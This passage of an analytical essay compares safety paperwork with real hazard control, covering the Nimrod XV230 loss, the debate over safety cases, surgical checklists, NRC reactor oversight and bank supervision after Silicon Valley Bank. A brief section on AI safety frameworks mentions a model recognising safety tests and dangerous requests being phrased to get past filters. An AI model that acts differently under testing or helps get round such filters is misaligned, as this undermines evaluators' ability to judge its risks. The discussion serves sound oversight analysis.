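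Evaluators at an AI laboratory could feel a stronger pull towards the company's view. The field is small, so an evaluator may have former colleagues at the laboratory or hope to work there, probably for a much higher salary. Models also change so quickly that a seven-year posting makes little sense. But in a very short posting, an evaluator would spend much of the time learning how the laboratory works. If that takes four months, a one-year posting leaves eight useful months, or 67 percent of the time, while a three-year posting leaves 89 percent.

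A government could keep residents for two or three years and send outsiders to re-examine a random sample of their decisions. The outsiders would know less about the laboratory, but they would not have spent years listening to its explanations. They would need the power to reopen matters the resident had closed, because otherwise the laboratory would only have to convince the resident.

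## Comparing the paperwork with the hazard

Whoever employs an inspector, that inspector has to decide what to accept as evidence that a safeguard works. There are three questions to ask:

1. Does the required document exist?
2. Do people do what it requires?
3. Would doing so control the hazard?

BSI, a company that sells standards and audits, describes a facility that was supposed to flush an emergency wash station regularly. The binder in the front office held six consecutive weeks of signatures, but a tag on the plumbing showed that the last flush had been 11 weeks earlier, and the water ran rust-coloured. An inspector who read only the binder would have assumed that staff were flushing the station. Even a station that staff flush every week won't protect them if it is too far from where they handle acid.

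Each question takes more work than the one before. Suppose a checklist has 50 items, and an inspector can check each one against a document in 2 minutes or against actual practice in 30. In a seven-hour visit, the inspector can check all 50 items against documents in 100 minutes, or check only 14 items against practice. If the agency wants a completed checklist from every visit, inspectors will read documents.

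Findings about documents are also easier to defend. A firm can't dispute that a signature is missing, but its engineers can argue for months about whether a procedure is too weak. Managers put their effort into what inspectors ask for, which is how symbolic compliance begins: a firm produces the documents a rule asks for without changing the dangerous activity. In 2012, inspectors from the Fair Labor Association visited a Foxconn factory in Shenzhen that held a certificate for its safety management system. The factory had no programme for locking off machines during repairs, and its safety committee never met, according to ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits*.

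Sometimes an inspector can answer the third question without leaving the office. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes a butcher whose food-safety plan included a cooling speed for meat that was physically impossible. The plan also left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused an outbreak of illness. Inspectors had missed both faults.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

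The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod designated XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, as Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. All 14 people on board died.

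After a two-year investigation, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment low in the fuselage and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic extinguisher. Designers had created the danger in stages, fitting the hot duct in about 1969, adding another to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

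Rules introduced in 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case (a written argument that the aircraft was safe enough), so that engineers would find and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrod's safety case was a chance to re-examine design decisions that were up to 30 years old.

Haddon-Cave's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces what three organisations did with the fatal hazard, numbered H73.

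BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open, and gave the impression that they had finished the job.

The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod put a fairly junior person in charge of the project. It signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action.

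QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting and signed off the safety case without reading any of BAE's reports.

Three organisations had handled H73, and none had assessed it properly. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have noticed, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

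Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record like that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one fire per 100,000 hours. Part of the Nimrod's record also came from years when the aircraft were newer and the RAF used them less heavily than it did by 2006.

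He also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, which is likely but not certain. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which he calls a missed "wake up call", and people who did not act on that might not have acted on a well-written entry in a hazard list either. But with a correct entry, a named person would at least have had to accept the risk or pay to reduce it.

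### Leveson's case against safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, many people proposed safety cases for American offshore drilling. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the presidential commission on the spill, opposed them. She set out her argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised it in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

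Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already chosen. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she adds that somebody can always argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Reviewers have the same bias because they start from the developer's argument.

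She also argues that regulators would need to be experts in every kind of argument a company might choose. One European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex to understand, so officials accepted companies' probability calculations instead. When she asked how they could know that the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

Safety cases also take more staff. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58.

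Finally, she says that nobody has shown safety cases to work better than detailed rules, and that civil aviation has one of the best safety records without them. The aviation example is now less convincing, because the 737 MAX was certified under detailed rules, but her point about the lack of evidence still holds. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study and develop safety cases, call the worry about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without this bias.

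Leveson's use of the Nimrod accident is less convincing. In her slides, she says the inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave did write that they had produced a culture of "paper safety". But he also blamed the original design, budget cuts and constant reorganisation, and he recommended keeping safety cases in a slimmer form. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for front-line crews, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

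### What would make one trustworthy

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety-case rules and design Australia's regulator, answers Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that rigorous challenge by a regulator is the remedy for confirmation bias, and that Leveson pays too little attention to such challenge. Whoever writes fixed rules is also making an unproven claim that firms which follow them will be safe. Offshore platforms differ too much for any single set of detailed rules to suit them all.

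Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He writes that she gave no source and that North Sea figures don't support it. But he agrees that rigorous studies are scarce, and major accidents are too rare to settle the matter. The best evidence he cites is a 2003 literature review, in which some companies said that writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. That is a real benefit, but the evidence for it is companies' opinions rather than accident data.

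Wilkinson's remedy works only if the regulator has capable staff, so it does little to answer Leveson's other objections. A country with one inspector for every 58 installations probably shouldn't depend on safety cases, while one with an inspector per rig might.

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) tries to reduce the bias earlier, while engineers are still writing the argument. After each step, they have to list serious reasons it might be wrong and deal with each one before continuing. These challenges can be rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false, or undercutting challenges, which break the link between a claim and its evidence but leave open whether the claim is true.

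His example is a pump that delivers insulin. The first draft of the argument claims that the pump is safe for routine use because its makers have dealt with every hazard on their list: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The engineers then raise challenges:

- The factory may build something different from the design document.
- Users may modify the pump.
- Hospital staff may use it in ways the guide doesn't cover.
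- The list of hazards may be incomplete, and somebody has in fact reported an allergic reaction to the material of an earlier pump.

The engineers can rebut a challenge, change the design or the argument, add evidence that a document is reliable, set requirements for the pump's operators, or monitor the pump in use. Here they add allergy to the list and give users a way to report new hazards. Hawkins recommends keeping the challenges on file so that later readers can see what the engineers considered.

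On the Nimrod, this method would have required somebody to ask what would happen if fuel reached the hot duct, and they could have found the history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. But engineers can also be too easy on their own work. In the pump example, they dismiss the worry about modification because their tests showed the pump to be tamper-proof, but those tests covered only some kinds of tampering. Hawkins therefore adds an independent review, possibly several times during development. The reviewer should be someone who gains by finding a fault, or at least loses nothing by it, so it again matters who pays the auditor.

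The argument also has to stay current. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many safety cases leave their assumptions unstated, so when something changes, nobody can tell which conclusions it affects. If the pump's safety case records which claim depends on monthly maintenance, a hospital that switches to yearly maintenance can see that the claim no longer holds.

Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, replied to Leveson in the same mailing-list discussion. He saw no reason why good safety cases shouldn't be better than fixed rules, but he wasn't convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently produced good ones. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50. He also proposed experiments on smaller questions, such as which errors reviewers miss and whether they miss more when told that a system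 is probably safe. These experiments wouldn't require waiting for accidents, and they might settle more than the general debate has.

### What audits change

Safety audits are supposed to uncover problems like these. After a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. According to testimony Haddon-Cave quotes, they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

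In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae sorted roughly 300 corrective actions from about 70 audit reports by what each would change. Most concerned documents and records, and few changed a physical hazard.

Managers often track how many actions they have completed. Suppose an audit calls for 20 actions, 19 to correct forms and one to replace a broken guard on a saw. A manager who has corrected only the forms can report 95 percent progress while the saw remains as dangerous as before.

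The count has limits as evidence. A corrected procedure can reduce danger if people follow it, so an action that changes only a document isn't always wasted. Some sites may also have had few physical faults. But it would be surprising if so many workplaces had faults mostly in their paperwork and so few in their machines. More likely, auditors found mostly paperwork faults because they had mostly examined paperwork.

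Each of these actions can also leave behind a form that somebody has to keep filling in. In 2018, Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. They described three ways it builds up:

- duplication, as when a worker enters the same hazard on two forms
- generalisation, as when a firm applies a rule for dangerous work to all work
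- over-specification, as when a procedure prescribes details that make no difference

Requirements are easier to add, especially after an accident, than to remove, because whoever removes one may get the blame for the next accident. Suppose a building site adds ten forms a year and drops two. After ten years it has 80 more forms. If each takes a supervisor five minutes a week, the extra forms take almost seven hours a week that the supervisor could have spent watching the work.

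AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes research that found the same pattern in construction. After serious incidents, firms often imposed blanket requirements on jobs where the danger didn't exist. Other practices no longer served their purpose, and some were based on mistaken beliefs, such as that a site's total injury rate reliably indicates how likely a serious injury is. One safety coordinator said of a generic policy, "it does not match what we actually do now."

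Clutter also makes workers cynical. People who have to sign six pointless forms are likely to sign the seventh without reading it, even if it shows whether the power is off.

Firms should still be careful about which requirements they drop. A weekly test of a fire pump looks useless in every year without a fire. A firm can't tell from a lack of accidents whether a requirement is pointless or guards against something rare, so it has to ask which hazard the requirement addresses and how. If nobody can answer, the firm can try dropping the requirement at a few sites first.

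### When a checklist works

Surgery provides the best evidence on whether a checklist can prevent harm, because hospitals perform many operations and record who dies. The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud, in stages, before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that antibiotics have been given in time, and count the sponges.

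*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Many health systems then adopted the checklist, and Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after each hospital began using a checklist.

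| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Death rate before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Death rate after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The Ontario rates are adjusted for differences between patients, and neither change there was statistically significant. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The results are compatible with anything from a reduction in deaths of about a fifth to a slight increase, but they rule out anything close to the halving in the first study.

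One explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed, and staff knew researchers were watching them. Deaths fell most at the four hospitals in poorer countries. At the other four, in Toronto, London, Seattle and Auckland, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain, since many of their teams probably did most of the items already.

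The other explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams completed the form without doing the checks. The figures showing that they used the checklist in nearly every operation came from the hospitals themselves. At an American children's hospital whose records showed complete use, teams skipped some items in every operation that observers watched. The eight hospitals in the first study, by contrast, had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained staff to use it. Even there, the share of patients who received all six safety measures that researchers tracked rose only from 34 to 57 percent.

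In a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, which Haugen and colleagues published in 2015, surgical departments began using the checklist in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent of operations. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can prevent complications when teams actually use it, and that a government can't get the same benefit by requiring hospitals to report that teams use it. It is unclear how much of Ontario's disappointing result came from teams ticking boxes without doing the checks, and how much from care that was already good.

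The surgical checklist also has advantages that many regulatory checklists lack. It is short, the people doing the work use it themselves, and they go through it while they can still fix what they find. For example, a nurse who notices before the first cut that the patient hasn't been given antibiotics can make sure they are given, while an inspector who finds the omission in the records a month later can only note it.

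### An AI developer's safety framework

AI developers' safety frameworks contain promises that an outsider can examine in the same way. In a typical one, the company says that before releasing a model, it will test whether the model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and will add safeguards if it could.

| Question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
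| Does the document exist? | A published threshold, a named test, and a dated report on this model | A statement that the company takes biological risks seriously |
| Did the company follow it? | Test logs that match the released version; a record of who approved the release and when; proof that the safeguards run everywhere customers can reach the model | A report on an earlier version |
| Would it control the hazard? | Trials of whether novices do better with the model; attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards; records of misuse after release | A high score on the company's own list of forbidden questions |

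A sincere company is most likely to fail on the third row. Suppose its filter blocks 99 of 100 dangerous requests that its own staff wrote, but only 70 of 100 that outside experts wrote. The company has followed its document, but anyone who knows how to phrase a dangerous request can still get help.

Published reviews have mostly examined companies' safety documents. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named a capability level at which they would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent.

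Those scores partly reflect demanding criteria, since nobody yet knows how to quantify some of these risks reliably. They also don't measure what companies do. A firm could ignore an excellent framework, or have careful engineers despite a thin one. The review is most useful on the third question, because a framework that sets no level at which the company would stop can't require it to stop, even if staff follow it faithfully.

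California's SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework. This addresses the second question but leaves the third largely to the company. The level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed would go further, because auditors would rerun some of the company's tests.

A safety case could require a company to address all three questions in one argument. *Safety Cases Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts safety cases with the usual practice of running some tests for dangerous abilities before release, which leaves a company free to release the model whatever the tests find. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies don't always release a model regardless of the results, but the choice was still OpenAI's. The post also describes a safety case as an attempt to prove that an AI system is safe. This overstates what a safety case can do because,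 as Hawkins explains, most safety arguments can only make a claim more or less probable.

Hawkins's undercutting challenges are especially important here. A model that recognises a safety test isn't necessarily dangerous, but the test result becomes weaker evidence of safety, and the developer has to make up for that with other evidence. METR raised challenges of this general kind in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, where it accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. A regulator can learn much more from such a review than from a signature.

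Leveson's point about expertise applies fully here too. The European Commission's model evaluation unit is small, and it would have to judge long technical arguments from companies that know far more about their models than it does. Until it has more experts, the unit could ask for short arguments about the two or three worst hazards, with the strongest known objection to each argument.

### Signs of a paper exercise

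People without technical training can often tell when a safety document is for show. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults that he found in military safety cases, and several of these signs come from his list:

- **The people who do the work haven't seen it.** A maintenance worker or a test engineer should recognise the procedure and be able to say where it goes wrong.
- **Small and catastrophic hazards get equal space.** Two pages on tripping and two on explosion suggest that the writer was filling in a template.
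- **Serious items were still open when someone approved it.** "Further work required" is an honest entry in a draft, but it is a poor basis for a signature.
- **Nothing changed because of it.** Ask which design, limit or release date is different as a result. After months of analysis there should be at least one.
- **It contains no bad news.** Real systems have limits, and a useful document states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
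- **It describes an older system.** The date should be later than the last important change to the equipment, the software or the way people use it.
- **The reviewer can't name its weakest point.** QinetiQ's representatives could not have done so, because they had not read the reports.

Length is a less reliable sign. Haddon-Cave complains of documents padded to justify an invoice, but a two-page document can be just as empty, and a complicated plant may need a long one. An inspector with only an hour could pick the worst hazard in the document, go to where it could happen, and ask the people there what would stop it.

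## Deciding how serious a violation is and how to respond

Once an inspector has shown that a safeguard doesn't work, the agency has to decide how serious the fault is and how to respond. Treating every fault as urgent will tie up its staff on small ones and lead firms to stop taking its warnings seriously, but if it waits for proof of danger, it may act too late. An agency can settle these questions in advance, with a numerical scale or a fixed penalty, or leave them to its officials' judgement. American regulators of nuclear power, banks and water pollution have tried both, and the nuclear and bank regulators changed their methods substantially in 2025 and 2026.

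### A scale for nuclear faults

The NRC rates most reactor faults by how much they add to the yearly chance of damage to the core, which holds the fuel. The calculation compares the plant's risk with and without the fault, and scales the difference by how long the fault lasted:

added chance = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × share of the year the fault lasted

For example, a plant might have a normal core damage rate of 2 × 10^-5 a year, or once in 50,000 years. A backup pump breaks, which raises the rate to 8 × 10^-5 a year, and nobody notices for 30 days. The added chance of core damage is 6 × 10^-5 × 30/365, or about 5 × 10^-6, so the finding is white.

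| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | How long the broken pump would have to go unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10^-6 | Up to 6 days |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 6 to 61 days |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | More than 61 days |
| Red | Above 10^-4 | Not possible, since a full year adds only 6 × 10^-5 |

The NRC uses the colours in a chart called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee each plant. A plant with only green results gets the ordinary inspections, and one with worse results gets extra inspections.

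The NRC introduced the scale in 2000 because its previous ratings had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. A common unit lets the agency compare a broken pump with a badly written procedure. A missing signature that endangers nobody is rated green, even if the violation is easy to prove.

The result still depends on judgement. If the plant's engineers persuade the NRC that operators would probably have started a spare pump by hand, the rate with the fault might be 3 × 10^-5 instead of 8 × 10^-5. The added chance would then be about 8 × 10^-7, and the finding would be green. NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) therefore requires staff to explain the assumptions that most affect a result. They must not choose a pessimistic assumption merely because they are uncertain. To keep arguments over assumptions from dragging on, they also have a target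 of 255 days from discovering a fault to issuing the final rating.

The scale counts only faults that the operator's poor performance caused. If a part fails by chance, the NRC treats the failure as part of the plant's normal risk. It also rates faults with separate causes one at a time, even if they overlapped, and assumes each time that the rest of the plant was in its usual condition.

Rating each failure separately can hide most of the danger. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. Core damage follows if outside power and both generators fail. If one generator is broken for 30 days, the probability of core damage rises by about 8 × 10^-6, which is rated white. If both are broken for the same 30 days, for unrelated reasons, it rises by about 8 × 10^-4, which is far into red. The NRC would record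 two white findings, and their sum would be about one-fiftieth of the true increase.

The Action Matrix was supposed to make up for this by responding to several findings together, but the NRC's commissioners weakened that protection early in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that several white results together no longer trigger the next level of oversight. The change is reasonable for unrelated faults, since three that each add 2 × 10^-6 come to 6 × 10^-6, which is still white. It is harder to defend for related faults like the two broken generators. NRC staff can still depart from the matrix, and they consider all the faults present when deciding whether to send a special inspection team, but both safeguards depend on somebody noticing how the faults overlap.

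### Davis-Besse and faults that nobody has found

A rating can reflect only problems that somebody has found. Before workers discovered the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in March 2002, it had no effect on the plant's ratings, and the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. The agency rated the finding red in 2003, long after the immediate danger had passed.

The early signs would probably not have scored highly either. A filter clogged with rust adds almost nothing to the chance of core damage. It mattered at Davis-Besse because the rust was a sign of corrosion elsewhere, and a scale that measures only a fault's own consequences leaves out what the fault might reveal. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the plant to shut down by the end of December so that inspectors could look for cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid. It let the plant run until mid-February instead,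 without knowing about the hole.

So the scale is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, and the NRC has cut those heavily. In July 2025 it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, instead of aiming, as before, for a number between the minimum and the maximum. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners approved a larger revision, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Together the changes reduce routine inspection by 38 percent. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* puts the reduction at 773 hours a year, from 2,018 to 1,245.

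In NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the agency's staff base the case for the cut on 25 years of improvement. The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the scale's first five years. Since 2015, the average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70 percent lower than before. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent.

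The shutdown figures are good evidence, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is present. The figures for findings are weaker evidence, because some of the fall came from changes to the thresholds for security findings, and the number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. Green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose afterwards. None of these figures shows how much of the improvement came from inspection, or whether the improvement will continue with a third less inspection.

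The details of these cuts matter more than their total. NRC staff dropped five procedures, partly because those procedures had uncovered few problems, and moved the most important checks into others. They also recommended spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse. That may be sensible, since most plants of this type have replaced their reactor lids with more resistant ones. But like the weekly test of a fire pump, a check for a rare and severe fault can be worth doing even if it seldom finds anything.

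The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. The staff had recommended a combined inspection every year, which would have cut the average from 280 hours to 175. The commissioners chose one every three years, after the chairman argued that other inspections could sample engineering work. They asked for a review of the new arrangement after 24 months, when many plants may not yet have had an inspection under it.

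The NRC also changed which faults it records. Inspectors had disagreed for years about when a problem was more than minor and belonged in a report. The number of green findings differed markedly between regions, most of all in 2013, and training narrowed the gap only temporarily. New criteria should make these decisions more consistent, but they will also leave more small faults out of the reports. Plants must still correct those faults, though inspectors looking for a pattern, such as filters that keep clogging, will have fewer written records to search. At least one staff member formally objected to the new screening process, and the NRC has not published the objection.

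Finally, to avoid punishing operators for looking for faults, white findings that they identify themselves no longer count in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still check the repair. That aim justifies leniency about the fault but is a poor reason to leave it out of the overall assessment. An operator that reports four white faults in a year may need more help, even though it is more honest than one that hides them.

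### Which weaknesses in a bank deserve a warning

Bank examiners also have to judge how serious a fault is, but they have no equivalent of core damage to measure it against. An examiner who finds a weakness can mention it informally, issue a formal warning that the bank must act on (a "matter requiring attention"), or recommend an enforcement action such as an order to stop. For decades the law let regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" without defining the term.

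The three federal agencies that supervise American banks have all narrowed what justifies the stronger steps. The Federal Reserve issued principles in November 2025 and revised them in May 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a joint rule in August 2026 that has been in force since 2 November.

*Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a practice as unsafe or unsound. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be likely to materially harm them or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Financial harm means damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings or access to cash, or greater exposure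 to market prices.

The test for a formal warning also requires imprudence, but a lower chance of harm is enough. Examiners must show that material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. An actual violation of banking law can justify a warning without proof of imprudence or expected harm.

The Federal Reserve uses different words for the same steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* describes the May revision.

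| Step | OCC and FDIC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Informal observation | A weakness too small for a warning; the bank does not have to act | Much the same, and usually also a more serious problem that the bank found itself and is promptly fixing |
| Formal warning | Imprudence that could reasonably be expected to do material harm, or an actual violation of banking law | A "significant probability of significant harm", or significant harm already done |
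| Enforcement against an unsafe practice | Imprudence that is likely to do material harm, or already has | An "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

None of these tests contains a number. The OCC and FDIC refused to define "likely" as at least 51 percent, or to set a period within which the harm had to be likely, because they thought such precision would be false. They have a point, but the word still leads examiners to focus on probable losses rather than severe ones. A practice with a 60 percent chance of costing a bank $100 million has an expected loss of $60 million, while one with a 5 percent chance of costing it $5 billion has an expected loss of $250 million. Only the first harm is likely in the ordinary sense. An examiner could still act on the second by arguing that it puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk, so the clause about the fund may be the most important part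 of the definition.

The argument for the reforms is that less important criticisms draw attention away from serious risks. Supporters told the OCC and FDIC that a high share of examiners' criticisms concerned matters other than financial risk, and that bank employees were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. A board with 30 criticisms to answer may spend no more time on a dangerous bond portfolio than on an outdated policy manual. In the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025), Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, described the new approach as "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it.

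Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously held Bowman's post, argued against this approach in a speech the same day. Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025) summarises his warning that limiting examiners to material financial risks and giving less weight to management quality would make it harder to deal with problems early. A bank with poor controls may report good profits for years, because the losses come only when conditions change. By the time the weakness shows in the accounts, the remedies are fewer and more expensive. Barr also objected to letting banks' internal auditors decide whether a problem had been fixed.

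Critics of the OCC and FDIC proposal likewise argued that poor policies and procedures give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' experience. But the agencies didn't show that the link was absent. They hold decades of confidential examination reports, which researchers could compare with banks' later losses. It's a pity that they settled the matter without publishing such a comparison.

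The rule is already having a large effect. FDIC chair Travis Hill said the agency had closed or was closing a large majority of its outstanding criticisms, and that others met the new test and would become formal warnings, Banking Dive reported. Jeremy Kress, a banking-law scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that the rule exceeds the agencies' legal authority and that the next administration should rescind it. The OCC has also proposed separating "substantive" violations of law from "technical" ones.

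### Silicon Valley Bank

Both sides cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value. The percentage loss is roughly the rise in rates multiplied by the bonds' duration, a measure of how long an investor waits for the money. A rise of three percentage points therefore cuts the value of a bond with a duration of about six years by about 18 percent. On $90 billion of bonds, the loss is about $16 billion, close to the bank's entire equity. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

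The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, and Barr led the review that the Fed published that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Many concerned governance, risk management and other processes. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in several earlier examinations, but they didn't issue a formal finding about them until November 2022, after most of the damage was done. This fits Bowman's argument well, because examiners had issued many findings without giving enough weight to the risk that destroyed the bank.

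But some of the process findings pointed to the eventual cause of the bank's failure well before its losses did. In November 2021, before interest rates began to rise, examiners criticised how the bank tested whether it could survive a loss of deposits and how it planned for emergency funding. In May 2022 they criticised its board's oversight and its internal audit.

The bank's own risk model is even better evidence for Barr. It had shown breaches of the bank's limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money. This reduced the reported risk without changing the bonds it held. An examiner who looked only at the reported figure would have seen an improvement, so to see the danger, the examiner had to question how the bank had produced it. That kind of question can look like fussing over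 process.

The OCC and FDIC say their new test for a warning could have caught the problem, because a large rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They are probably right about 2022, but by then the bank already owned the bonds. A warning would have been most useful in 2021. That December, the typical forecast among Federal Reserve policymakers was that rates would be about 0.9 percent at the end of 2022, and the actual rate was above 4 percent. The rule allows examiners to consider outcomes other than the most likely one, but a bank that wanted to resist a warning in 2021 could have cited the forecast of its own supervisor, the Federal Reserve.

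A numerical test that the Federal Reserve is developing looks more promising. One version would count harm as significant if a loss left the bank below the "well capitalized" standard with its assets valued at current market prices. That test would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank by the autumn of 2022, regardless of how examiners judged its paperwork. It would not have flagged the bank in 2021, when its bonds had lost little value.

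Neither a narrower nor a broader test would have made the response faster. Examiners began work on an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 and had not delivered it when the bank failed. The review attributed the delay to a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. It criticized the Federal Reserve's own work, but Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, and the review supports his view of how supervision should work.

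A sensible rule would have examiners classify processes by what depends on them. An outdated policy on choosing office suppliers doesn't make a bank's accounts unreliable, but a wrong model of depositors' behaviour makes every figure for interest-rate risk wrong, so examiners should treat it as a financial risk before any loss appears. The OCC and FDIC rule allows this reading, but examiners whose managers have just closed most of their old criticisms may be reluctant to try it.

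### What uniform penalties would do

An agency that has judged a violation serious may still be free to choose the penalty. It can then allow for a firm's circumstances, but it can also favour friends or treat similar cases differently. California's water regulators offer unusually good evidence on such discretion. Nine regional boards there enforce pollution limits, mostly using reports that the polluters must file. State policy sets out how to calculate a penalty, but the boards must judge factors such as intent and ability to pay.

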